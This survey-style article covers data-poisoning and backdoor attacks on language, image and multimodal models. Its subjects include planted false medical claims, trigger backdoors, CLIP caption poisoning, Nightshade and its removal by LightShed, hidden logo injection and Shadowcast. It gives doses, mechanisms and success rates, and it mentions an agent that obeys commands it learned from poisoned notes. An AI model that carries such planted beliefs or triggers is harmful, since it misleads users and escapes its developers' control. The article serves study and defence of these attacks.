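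A study of medical misinformation suggests that tests can miss planted false beliefs, even though a tester needs no secret phrase to find them and only has to ask about the subject. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of training text. They replaced as little as 0.001% of the tokens, or one in 100,000, with false medical claims, and models trained on the altered text were more likely to make harmful medical errors. According to Amplyfi, a market-intelligence company that summarised the study, existing benchmarks did not detect the manipulation.

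A likely reason is that a medical benchmark covers a whole field with a limited number of questions. If an attacker corrupts a few topics, most of the questions will be about other topics, and the score will hardly change. A tester who asked directly about a corrupted drug would be much more likely to notice, but would have to know which of thousands of drugs to ask about.

### Why a false belief is harder to plant than a trigger

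If a trigger appears only in the poisoned documents, every passage that contains it pushes the model's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. Adding a trillion tokens of clean text changes little, because none of it trains the model to follow the trigger with anything else.

A planted claim about a familiar subject competes with other pages on that subject. Suppose the maker of the Tarnwick gets 250 pages into a training set, all saying that it removes more lead than any other jug filter, and the set also contains 1,000 pages that name a different filter as the best. The maker has 20% of the pages on the question. If the developer builds a training set 20 times as large, with 20 times as many honest pages, the maker's 250 pages drop to 1.2%. Planted pages would make up 100% of the pages containing a trigger in both sets.

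The figures show only the direction of the effect, because a model doesn't simply count pages. Wording, repetition and the order of training presumably matter too. But the example shows why the result on 250 documents can't be assumed to hold for propaganda or product claims. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, no clean text contradicted the poison. To the extent that clean text does contradict a planted belief, the amount of it should matter again.

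The belief experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They made up 50 false factual comparisons, such as California being larger than Texas, and 50 product preferences, such as HP printers over Epson ones. The planted documents were conversations in which an assistant gave the attacker's answer to many versions of each question. After post-training, the poisoned models leaned towards the planted answers more than clean models did, even on wordings that weren't in their training data. One 7-billion-parameter model produced an answer in which Texas was slightly smaller than California, with false areas for both.

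So a model can learn a false claim about a well-known subject and keep it through post-training. But Zhang and colleagues used a large amount of poisoned text, 100 million tokens in all, or about 1 million per comparison if they divided it evenly. They tried smaller amounts only for gibberish, so the experiment doesn't show the minimum needed to plant a false belief. Their test was also fairly lenient, because the attack succeeded if the model rated the false answer as more probable than the true one. That is easier than getting a chatbot to state the falsehood unprompted in a long answer.

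The amount of competition also depends on the exact question. Many pages give the area of Texas or California, but far fewer compare the two. A million tokens of planted comparisons might exceed everything else written on that point. The hoax about Donald Trump and rabies similarly involved a new question about a famous person.

The medical study can't settle the matter on its own, but it suggests where competing text is scarcest. In its supplement, Alber and colleagues count how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Depression, strokes and blood pressure are among the most common subjects, and the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. If competing text protects a model, a false claim about a rarely mentioned drug should be easier to plant than one about blood pressure. Most of the medical material came from PubMed's archives of research papers and abstracts, where a stranger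 can't simply post an article. But the fake eye disease did get into a peer-reviewed journal, in a paper that cited it.

Hu and colleagues' experiment falls somewhere between planting a trigger and planting a belief. Their most effective documents were ordinary-looking technical notes that presented the link between signal and command as a fact, with no examples of an agent obeying the attacker. The agent later acted on that link. This suggests that plain prose can teach a model a falsehood that affects what it does. But the file paths were invented, so the poison was again the only training text about them.

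Evidence from real propaganda is consistent with beliefs needing a higher dose, but doesn't prove that they do. Waight and colleagues used 6,400 scripted articles to shift a small model's answers, but they didn't look for the smallest number that would work. Researchers could test this by planting the same false claim in training sets of different sizes and varying how much true text on the subject each one contained. If 250 documents worked every time, the competition argument would be wrong, and the Tarnwick's maker wouldn't need to plant more text to outweigh what others had written about water filters.

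## Did the attacks move from text to images, or did images come first?

Research on data poisoning began with text, but most early attacks on neural networks, the kind of model behind today's AI, used images, and text attacks on them followed about two years later. Researchers were measuring how few planted examples it takes to change a model long before chatbots were available, and for several years most of those examples were images. The usual account is that attacks began with text and spread to images, audio and video as AI systems learned to handle them, which fits the products people use reasonably well.

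### Poisoned spam filters

Spam filters were among the first security tools to use machine learning, so attackers targeted them first, according to the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). Another survey, *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), cites work on "Bayesian poisoning" from as early as 2004. Spammers added random or innocent-looking words to their messages, hoping to get them past the filter. Many filters keep learning from incoming mail, so the added words could also change how a filter treated later messages.

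Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, measured the damage in 2008. They attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads, which scores every word by where it has appeared before. Leaving aside a correction for rare words, the score is:

spam score = share of spam containing the word ÷ (share of spam containing the word + share of legitimate mail containing the word)

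The attacker sends messages that contain an entire English dictionary. The recipient correctly marks them as spam, and the filter learns that ordinary words are signs of spam. As an invented example, suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and "meeting" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. The word's spam score is 0.05. After 101 dictionary messages, it appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to 0.51. The scores of thousands of other words rise at the same time, and the filter starts to flag legitimate mail.

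In the experiment, adding 101 such messages to 10,000 made the filter useless to most people. Nelson and colleagues admit that "1% of the messages" makes the attack look more efficient than it was, because each message was very long. When planted messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other messages combined.

They also tried a more discreet version, in which a contractor stops a customer from seeing a rival's bid by sending spam full of the rival's name and products. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target email, the filter classified 60% of the 20 emails tested differently.

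### From handwritten digits to stop signs

Blaine Nelson, who led the spam study, also worked on an early experiment with images. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes an attack on a method that learns a boundary between two classes of examples. The attack works on any data that can be represented as numbers, but its effects are easy to see on handwritten digits. The researchers took a 7, labelled it as a 1, and had software adjust the pixels to do as much damage to the model as possible. The bottom of the 7 straightened, making the digit look more like a 1.

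In their example runs, adding one such picture to 100 training pictures raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A follow-up, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), reports a weaker effect in a larger experiment, where poisoned examples had to make up at least 4–6% of the training data to raise the error rate to 15–20%.

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built a backdoor into a neural network that recognised American street signs. The network read ordinary signs about as well as a clean one, which made the backdoor hard to catch, but it misread more than 90% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. The researchers also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoor partly survived when they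 retrained the network's last layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on ordinary pictures and 61.6% accurate on pictures with the sticker.

But the attacker in *BadNets* controls the whole training process, as a dishonest contractor might, so its results are weak evidence of what a stranger could do by publishing pictures. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) assumes a less powerful attacker, such as an insider who slips between a few and a few tens of pictures into the training set of a face-recognition badge system.

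*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proposed an attack that needed no insider, because the planted pictures had correct labels. Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to mistake one particular photo of a fish for a dog. The attacker uses software to alter a photo of a dog so slightly that people see no difference, but enough that the network's internal description of it nearly matches that of the fish photo. A reviewer correctly labels the altered photo "dog". When the network learns to classify that photo as a dog, it also learns to classify the fish photo as one.

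One planted picture worked in all 1,099 tests, each with a different target. But the conditions favored the attack, because only the last layer of the network was being trained, and it had more adjustable numbers (2,048) than there were training pictures (1,801), so it could fit every example exactly. When the whole network was being trained, Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 pictures and succeeded at most 60% of the time. Those networks had already had some training, and *MetaPoison* (2020) later claimed the first success against networks trained from scratch.

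Shafahi and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could leave poisoned pictures on the web and wait for a bot to collect them. That was five years before the first propaganda sites under the Pravda name appeared.

### Text catches up

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, complained that research on backdoors had mainly dealt with images. They poisoned 1% of a set of film reviews, and a chosen sentence then made the model misclassify a review about 95% of the time. Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (January 2020), in *Humpty Dumpty*, showed that someone who can edit a public collection of text, such as Wikipedia, can change which words a system treats as similar in meaning. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, needed only 50 planted examples, none of which mentioned James Bond, to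 make a model frequently rate any text that mentioned him as positive. They also got a translation system to turn "iced coffee" into "hot coffee".

Images probably came first here because neural networks were already known for image recognition, and because an attacker can change a pixel slightly without anyone noticing, whereas changing a word usually changes the meaning of the sentence.

### How CLIP matches pictures with captions

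The next step was CLIP, an OpenAI model that combined the two media by learning from pictures paired with their captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million of these image-text pairs from the internet to train it (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One half of CLIP turns pictures into embeddings and the other half does the same for text, so the model can compare any picture with any caption.

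During training, the software takes a batch of N pairs and compares every picture with every caption. Of the N² combinations, N are the original pairs. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion combinations. The software adjusts the parameters to bring each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and push it away from the others. The quantity it tries to reduce is the contrastive loss:

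loss = −(1 ÷ 2N) × Σᵢ [ log( e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( e^(sᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

sᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture i and caption j, and τ is a number, also learned in training, that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The first fraction compares picture i's match with its own caption to its matches with all the captions in the batch. The second does the same for caption i and all the pictures. In a batch of four, a model that gave every pair the same similarity would have fractions of ¼ and a loss of 1.39. If the fractions rose to 0.9, the loss would fall to 0.11.

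The formula does not account for whether a caption is true. If someone uploads a photo of a dog with a caption about basketball, the software treats the two as a correct pair and moves their numerical representations closer together.

Once trained, CLIP can sort pictures into categories that nobody labelled in advance. The user writes a description of each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and the software picks the description whose embedding is closest to the picture's.

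### Three false pairs among three million

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked this kind of training in two ways. The first aims to make the model misread one particular picture. The attacker adds several copies of the picture to the training data, each with a different caption about the wrong subject. The researchers tested this on versions of CLIP they trained on Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned pictures from the web. With three miscaptioned copies in the data, the models put the picture in the attacker's chosen category 40% of the time, out of 1,000 possible categories.

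Three pairs can be enough because the chosen picture appears nowhere else in the collection, so there is no correct caption to contradict the false ones. A trigger that appears only in poisoned documents has the same advantage. The training software also went through the collection 30 times, so it processed a false pair 90 times in all. Carlini and Terzis also point out that models of this kind tend to fit their training examples very closely.

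The captions have to differ because the model can bring a false pair together either by moving the picture's embedding towards the caption's, as the attacker wants, or by moving the caption's towards the picture's. If many different captions share one picture, moving the picture's embedding is simpler than moving every caption's.

The second attack plants a backdoor. Carlini and Terzis put a small checkerboard patch, covering less than 1% of the image, on many different pictures and gave them all captions about the attacker's category. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01% of the collection, the model assigned pictures with the patch to that category 50% of the time. This attack needs more poisoned pairs than the first, presumably because the model has to learn to react to the patch whatever else is in the picture. But it is more useful to an attacker, who can add the patch to any picture later instead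 of choosing one in advance. Neither attack noticeably lowered the models' accuracy on other pictures.

| | Misreading one picture | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker adds | Copies of one picture with false captions | Different pictures, all with the same patch and false captions |
| Pairs added to 3 million | 3 (0.0001%) | 300 (0.01%) |
| What the model gets wrong | That picture | Any picture with the patch |
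| Success rate | 40% | 50% |

Carlini and Terzis saw something similar with images four years before Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents could poison language models of very different sizes. The effect of 300 poisoned image-caption pairs stayed about the same whether the training set held 50,000 pairs or 3 million. The effect of 75 poisoned pairs was steady until the training set reached a million pairs, then weakened. Bigger models were also easier to poison. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked in one with 5 million, and worked every time in one with 30 million. In these tests the researchers measured how similar the patch made two images' embeddings, because counting wrong answers would have meant training far more models.

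The first attack depended somewhat on the size of the collection. In a different, larger collection of 15 million pairs, 15 false pairs succeeded only 20% of the time, half the first attack's success rate with five times as many false pairs. Carlini and Terzis still describe the larger collection as not much harder to poison.

Nobody has shown that 300 pairs would be enough in a collection as large as CLIP's. If success depends on the share of poisoned pairs rather than their number, 0.01% of 400 million is 40,000 pairs, which someone buying up lapsed domains could still have supplied cheaply. The threat was also rather theoretical in 2021, when Carlini and Terzis wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody was yet using such models where security was critical.

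### When products began to see and hear

AI search began with text. Microsoft described Bing, before it could accept pictures, as "text-only search & chat". On 18 July, Microsoft's *Furthering our AI ambitions* (2023) announced that Bing Chat users could upload a picture and search the web with it. Google had added a similar feature, Google Lens, to its chatbot Bard the week before, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Now Supports Visual Search* (2023). On 25 September, OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced that ChatGPT would accept pictures and speech.

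Video took longer. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, notes that the Chinese developer Qwen released its first model for both audio and video, Qwen2.5 Omni, on 27 March 2025. Other companies may have released such a model earlier, so this is only the latest possible date for the first one.

These dates fit the usual account but don't explain much. AI search handled text only a few months before it handled images, and the best-documented hoaxes came after it could handle both. When chatbots began to describe the fake eye disease in April 2024, ChatGPT had been accepting pictures for about half a year, yet the hoax consisted of blog posts and papers. The Dark Sourcery scammers did use pictures, but their campaign came to light more than two years later.

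A better explanation is that AI search mostly finds pages by their words and gives the model text. Writing a false sentence is also easier than doctoring a photograph. When a user uploads their own photo, such as one of the contents of their fridge, an attacker has no chance to plant a picture. The attacker needs a user who uploads the planted picture or a product that fetches pictures by itself. Bing's visual search did connect a user's picture to the open web, but an attacker could exploit that by writing false text on the pages it found.

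### Many image attacks are still text attacks

The term "image attack" can mean several things, because a system may never process the image. The examples below again use the fictional Tarnwick water filter.

| Route | What the system receives | Example | Is it still a text attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text and metadata | Words on the page, the title, the description or the file name | A plain photo of the Tarnwick has the title "laboratory test winner" | Yes |
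| Caption | The caption's words in a search, or the picture and caption together in training | Photos of a rival's filter carry captions about cracked jugs | Yes in a search, partly in training |
| Text read off the picture | Words that the software recognises in the pixels | The Tarnwick's box shows a made-up award | Yes, but the words are inside an image |
| Transcript | Speech turned into text | A presenter in a video says the filter came first | Yes |
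| Sampled frames | Still pictures taken from a video at intervals | A staged test shows brown water coming out of the rival's filter | No, unless the words in the frame do the work |
| Direct embedding | Numbers computed from the pixels or the sound | Invisible changes make a photo of the rival's filter resemble a rusty pipe to the model | No |

Metadata can also be a way to poison data. Radford and colleagues describe earlier work in which a model learned from the titles, descriptions and hashtags of 100 million photos. Anyone who can title a photo can add text to a collection like that. A system that retrieves a video may also receive only text. OmniThink received just a text snippet for the YouTube video it kept retrieving.

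Attacks that use false captions are harder to classify as text or image attacks. In the first attack by Carlini and Terzis, the picture could be an ordinary photo and only the captions were false. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists later attacks on image-text models, including some that poison only the text. Yet software that reads only the captions has little to find, because a phrase like "a photo of a basketball" is harmless by itself. A defender has to check whether each caption matches its picture.

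Software that scans only a page's text misses words inside a picture. CLIP learned to read such words during its general training, so a vision-language model may read a slogan on a box much as it would a sentence on a web page. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), a survey of attacks on models that handle several media, also describes prompt injection through instructions hidden in pictures or sound.

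Attacks on embeddings need no words. Jain and colleagues describe pictures that look normal to people but have embeddings close to those of an unrelated concept. These pictures mislead a model that has already been trained. The altered dog photo worked in much the same way, but Shafahi and colleagues used it to change a model during training.

Jain and colleagues analysed 65 studies in detail. Of these, 58 involved images or video, 9 involved audio, and 4 specifically targeted video. The survey excluded models that handle only text, so it can't show that researchers now study images more than text. Only 11 of the 65 studies were about poisoning a model's training. Most of the others examined ways to mislead or misuse a finished model.

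## How do poisoned pictures change what a model learns?

Poisoned pictures can change what an image generator draws, what a model says about a photograph, or both. In several experiments, 50 to 100 poisoned pictures were enough. But in most of those experiments, researchers fine-tuned an existing model on a small dataset, and nobody has publicly shown that poisoned pictures altered a model in commercial use. The best-known poisoning tool, Nightshade, is unusual because its makers built it for artists who want to keep their work out of AI training.

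### A dog that the model learns as a cat

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learn from image-text pairs, as CLIP does, but they learn to create pictures. During training, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model uses the caption to help predict that noise. A trained generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time until it has a picture that fits the user's prompt. To save computing power, Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each picture, a set of numbers that a program called an encoder computes from the pixels.

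Nightshade exploits the encoder. Suppose somebody wants a generator to draw cats when users ask for dogs:

1. They collect photos of dogs with captions that mention a dog.
2. They choose a typical picture of a cat.
3. Software changes the pixels of each dog photo slightly, until the encoder's numbers for the photo are close to its numbers for the cat. People still see a dog.
4. They publish the photos with their captions, and a developer's crawler copies them.
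5. During training, the model receives the word "dog" together with numbers that describe a cat. After enough of these pairs, it draws cats for the prompt "dog".

Shafahi and colleagues disguised pictures in much the same way in 2018, to make a classifier mistake one particular fish for a dog. Nightshade targets a word instead of a single photo, so it affects everyone who uses that word in a prompt. Putting false captions on ordinary pictures, as Carlini and Terzis did with CLIP, would be simpler, but a person checking the pairs could notice a cat captioned "dog", whereas Nightshade's captions match what the checker sees.

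The attack can work with only a few poisoned pictures because even a huge collection has relatively few pictures for most words. Suppose a collection of 100 million pictures includes 20,000 whose captions mention hedgehogs. If an attacker adds 500 poisoned hedgehog pictures, they will make up only 0.0005% of the collection but 2.4% of its hedgehog pictures.

That is still a small minority, but it can outweigh the clean pictures. Real photos of hedgehogs vary in pose, background and caption wording, so their effects on the model's parameters partly cancel out. Nightshade's developers removed as much of this variation as they could from the poisoned pictures, so that they all push the model in nearly the same direction. The developers report that 50 poisoned pictures had a high probability of making SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, draw a cow when a prompt mentioned a car.

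The Nightshade paper got this result by continuing to train a finished SDXL model on far fewer pictures than it had originally learned from, so there were fewer clean pictures to counteract the poison. The attack also worked on a smaller generator trained from scratch. Nightshade is therefore better tested than most attacks on image generators, though not at the scale of a commercial generator.

The damage spreads to related words. A generator that has learned to draw cats for "dog" also tends to get "puppy" and "husky" wrong, because the part of the model that processes prompts gives these words similar embeddings. Users therefore can't avoid the problem by choosing a synonym. When the developers poisoned many unrelated words in the same model, its pictures got worse even for prompts that contained none of those words.

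### Why artists want to poison models

Artists helped to shape the tool. Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist* describes a discussion in late 2022 at which Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, offered artists his laboratory's help. His ideas included a tool that would turn scraped art into digital junk and a way to track how much of an artist's work had gone into a model, so that the artist could claim a share of the profit. The artist Karla Ortiz said she would like a more mischievous tool, one that made sure "bananas would come out" if someone typed her name into a prompt.

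The laboratory later made two tools, Glaze and Nightshade. According to the University of Cambridge, Glaze makes it harder for a model to learn an artist's style, while Nightshade teaches the model to connect that style with something unrelated. An artist's name should be an especially good target because the artist made most of the pictures that go with it, whereas the pictures that go with a word like "dog" come from many different people.

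Using Nightshade is a form of training poisoning, no matter who does it. But an artist who alters their own pictures and posts them on their own page is in a very different position from a seller who publishes a fake laboratory test. The altered pictures don't mislead human visitors, and they harm a model only if a developer trains on them. An artist who never agreed to that can reasonably say the developer should have asked.

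Artists also have few other ways to object. Ortiz and two other artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and two other companies in January 2023, and the case was still pending when Chicago magazine published its article more than two years later. Winning might not protect an artist's style, because copyright covers particular works, not a way of painting. OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would block some requests for pictures in the style of living artists, but other companies may not do the same.

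One objection to poisoning pictures is that it affects a university group or a volunteer project as much as a large company, and perhaps more, since a large company can afford better filters. It also affects people who use the model but had no part in collecting the data. Even a developer with permission to use a collection could find poisoned pictures in it if somebody else had uploaded them. The technique also has uses unrelated to protecting an artist's style. A vandal could use it to make a model produce cows when asked for cars.

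These objections seem weaker when the artist poisons only their own work and says so openly, because a developer can then leave that work out. They are much stronger against an artist who hopes to damage the model for everyone. Artists can use Nightshade either way, so it is hard to approve or condemn its use in general.

There is also a practical objection, which is that the tools may not protect anyone for long.

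### LightShed and the artists' dilemma

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) presented software that finds pictures treated with Nightshade, Glaze and similar tools and removes the hidden changes. The software detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and wrongly flagged none of the untreated ones. The University of Cambridge's announcement calls the 99.98% "accuracy" and omits the result for untreated pictures. That result is more useful to a developer filtering billions of pictures, because even a small rate of false alarms would throw away a lot of good training data.

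LightShed takes advantage of the fact that anyone can download the artists' tools. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models* explains the starting point: whoever wants to remove a protection can run the tool on ordinary pictures, which gives them each picture both with and without it. LightShed trains on such pairs until it can estimate the hidden pattern in a picture it has never seen. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) summarises the removal step as a subtraction:

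cleaned picture = protected picture − estimated pattern

The software decides whether a picture needs cleaning by measuring the entropy of the estimated pattern, which is roughly how much information it contains. An untreated picture should produce an almost blank pattern with low entropy, while a treated picture should produce a pattern whose entropy exceeds a set threshold. The method works because the artists' tools leave traces that are more regular than the pictures themselves.

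If a developer throws out every picture that LightShed flags, artists who only want to keep their work out of training get what they wanted. They lose if the developer cleans the pictures and trains on them, because the model still learns from their work. A developer who did that could hardly claim not to know that the artists had objected, which might matter in court.

Removing protections may also be getting easier. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose models for editing pictures can remove them without the paired examples that LightShed needs. The paper uses FLUX, an image model that anyone can download, to remove the added noise. Another method, Noisy Upscaling, adds random noise to a picture and then redraws it with Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a program for enlarging pictures.

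Developers can also keep a protected picture until someone finds a way to remove the protection. An artist can later download a better version of Nightshade, but that won't update the copies that crawlers have already taken.

TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) says that the existing tools offer "only a false sense of protection". This would be worst for artists who post work online that they would otherwise have kept private. The LightShed team argues that artists need to know about the weakness and hopes to help develop stronger tools. According to the LightShed website, the code is available only on request and only for research. The phrase "false sense of protection" slightly overstates the experiments, which show that a developer could remove the changes these tools make to images, but not that any developer does. The tools may still be worth using if they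 make more work for scrapers, even though they can fail.

People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade a combined 8.8 million times or so by the summer of 2025. Many of them probably tried a tool once and gave up. The total doesn't show how many poisoned pictures are online, let alone how many reached a training set.

### A logo that nobody asked for

Nightshade damages a model's ability to draw what a word describes, so users are likely to notice. An advertiser would prefer a model that works normally but adds a brand to its pictures. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to make image generators do this without a trigger in the prompt.

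Suppose the maker of the Tarnwick water filter uses software to add its logo to a collection of attractive pictures, placing it where it looks natural, such as on a mug, a backpack or a shop sign. The captions don't mention the logo. The maker uploads the collection to a website where people share training data. If someone fine-tunes an image generator on it and later asks for a backpack on a sunny hill, the backpack may have a Tarnwick logo on it.

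The attack works because a model also learns things that recur in its training pictures but are missing from the captions. In a preliminary test, Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on pictures that all contained the same toy, in different places and styles, with captions that never described it. The model then added the toy to pictures even when the prompt didn't mention it, such as a prompt for a cosy campfire scene.

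In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned SDXL on pictures from a large Midjourney collection, using eight invented logos, and checked how often each one appeared in new pictures. They also tried two triggers. One was the common prompt phrase "4K, high quality". The other was the word "backpack", which became a trigger because the logo appeared only on backpacks in the training pictures.

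| Share of training pictures with the logo | Logo appears, no trigger | Logo appears, trigger "4K, high quality" | Logo appears, trigger "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not reported | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not reported | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not reported | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not reported | not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | not reported | not reported |

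Without a trigger, the attacker has to alter a large part of the dataset. Even when every training picture contained the logo, it appeared in less than half of the pictures the model generated, so the "high success rates" in the paper's abstract need some qualification. With a trigger, altering 5% of the training pictures worked as well as altering all of them without one. Triggers also greatly reduce the amount of poisoned data needed in text attacks. When the logo is supposed to appear in every generated picture, training on pictures without it counteracts training on pictures with it.

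These doses are far out of reach for an attacker who can only put pictures on the web and hope a crawler finds them, but easy for one who publishes the entire dataset, which is the situation Jang and colleagues describe. The people most at risk are therefore hobbyists and small companies who fine-tune on datasets published by strangers, rather than users of a large company's image generator.

A buyer of such a dataset might not notice the alterations. People who reviewed a mixture of 25 altered pictures and 25 originals rejected few of the altered ones. GPT-4o rejected slightly more, but it also flagged some of the originals. The logo is odd only because it recurs, so it is hard to find by looking at the pictures one at a time. GPT-4o did better when it received several at once.

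The attack also doesn't depend on a particular encoder, because the logo is a visible part of the picture. It worked on the older Stable Diffusion 1.5, where the logo appeared in 27.6% of pictures, and on FLUX, where it appeared in 23.9%, again with every training picture altered. Software like LightShed would presumably miss the attack, since there is no hidden pattern to find. When Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on pictures from a poisoned generator, it also began to draw the logo.

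The paper suggests that repeatedly seeing a logo makes people like the brand, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. Its experiments measured only whether the logo appeared in generated images, not whether seeing it there would lead people to buy the brand's products.

### Wrong names and healthy junk food

Poisoned pictures can also make a vision-language model say false things about genuine photographs. *Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of attack. In a label attack, the model gives the wrong name for what it sees, such as identifying Donald Trump as Joe Biden. In a persuasion attack, it recognises roughly what is in the picture but describes it misleadingly, for instance by saying that a plate of junk food is rich in vitamins.

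The poisoned pairs resemble Nightshade's. To get Trump called Biden, the attacker uses a photo of Biden with a text about Biden, and changes the photo so that the model's vision encoder, the part that turns pictures into numbers, gives it nearly the same numbers as a photo of Trump. In symbols, software looks for the poisoned picture p that makes this distance as small as possible:

distance = ‖F(p) − F(t)‖, with every colour value of p within 8/255 of its value in b

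F is the encoder, t is a photo of Trump and b is the original photo of Biden. The limit of 8/255 allows each colour value to change by about 3% of its full range, which is too little for most people to see. A reviewer sees a photo of Biden with text about Biden, but the encoder gives the model numbers similar to those for a photo of Trump. The model therefore learns to write about Biden when it receives such numbers.

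To teach a model that junk food is healthy, the attacker starts with photos of nutritious meals and texts that explain why they are healthy. The attacker then changes the photos' pixels so that the encoder treats the meals like burgers and chips. Everything in the text is true of the meal in the photo, so reading it won't reveal the attack, whereas a careful reader could find a false claim in a text-only dataset.

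Xu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, on 3,500 ordinary image-text pairs plus between 5 and 200 poisoned ones. One label attack aimed to make the model mistake Trump for Biden, and the other aimed to make it mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. An attack counted as successful only if the model's answer named the wrong thing and didn't mention the right one. With 30 poisoned pairs, both attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time on photos that weren't in the training data. With 50, the Trump attack succeeded in more than 95% of tests and the warning-light attack in more than 80%. The model's scores on two standard tests of picture understanding barely changed.

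The persuasion attacks are harder to judge. One tried to make the model describe video games as good for children's physical health, but the unpoisoned model already did so for about half of the test pictures, so the attack's success rate has to be compared with about 50%, not zero. The junk-food attack is a clearer case of poisoning changing the model's answers. Human reviewers found the poisoned model's answers coherent and mostly relevant to the picture, although relevance dropped a little for junk food.

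The attack works best if the attacker knows which vision encoder the target uses. This condition is fairly easy to meet because many models share a few public encoders. Xu and colleagues also prepared pictures using two other models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and tested them on LLaVA-1.5. These attacks were weaker but generally still worked, and adding more poisoned pairs usually made them more successful. The exception was the junk food attack with pictures prepared on MiniGPT-v2.

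Three of the four attacks remained effective when Xu and colleagues compressed all the training pictures, even though JPEG compression discards fine detail and might have removed such small changes. Randomly cropping and resizing the pictures during training didn't stop the attacks either. So the ordinary handling of pictures on the web gives some protection at best. The researchers didn't test any purpose-built defences.

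Two features of the experiment helped the attacker. First, the clean dataset was tiny, so 50 poisoned pairs made up 1.4% of the total. Fifty might also be enough in a larger dataset if the number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share, as it did for triggers in text. But a larger dataset would probably also contain more ordinary photos of Trump with correct captions, which would counteract the poison. Second, the researchers kept the vision encoder fixed during fine-tuning, as is common, so the numbers the attacker had aimed for couldn't change during training.

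The most plausible attacker is someone who can contribute to a fine-tuning dataset, where a few dozen normal-looking pairs would not stand out.

### When a model draws and writes

Some newer models produce both pictures and text. They break pictures into tokens, much as a language model breaks up text, and generate words and pieces of pictures in one sequence. Such a model can therefore draw something and then write about it, with its own drawing as part of the input. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) used this in *Token by Token, Compromised* to make a poisoned picture lead to poisoned text.

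The attack used two kinds of planted training pairs. One kind linked a prompt containing an everyday trigger word to a picture with a certain logo or symbol. The other linked that picture to a text the attacker wanted, such as praise for the brand or a link to a website. No pair connected the trigger word to the text. A user who asked for a poster with the word "smart" in the prompt could get one with a pear logo on it, and the logo in the generated picture would then lead the model to add the advertisement.

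The pear stood for a brand, while a rainbow flag and an anarchy symbol stood for political messages. Braun and colleagues fine-tuned two open models, LIQUID and JanusPro, with poison in 1% of the training examples. They then counted how often the trigger produced the symbol in the picture, the chosen keyword in the text, or both:

| Trigger and target | Model | Picture | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
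| "smart", pear logo | LIQUID | 32.8% | 69.6% | 28.3% |
| "smart", pear logo | JanusPro | 21.7% | 32.4% | 20.3% |
| "proud", rainbow flag | LIQUID | 58.8% | 79.2% | 48.4% |
| "proud", rainbow flag | JanusPro | 91.0% | 98.9% | 90.3% |
| "freedom", anarchy symbol | LIQUID | 59.4% | 94.8% | 57.2% |
| "freedom", anarchy symbol | JanusPro | 78.9% | 99.8% | 78.8% |

The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 63.1% for JanusPro. That average includes both 90.3% for the flag and 20.3% for the logo, so it describes neither well. The same average for LIQUID is only about 45%. The logo was the hardest target for both models, possibly because their earlier training had included many rainbow flags but not the pear logo. If so, the attack would be less useful to an unknown company than to a political group with a familiar symbol.

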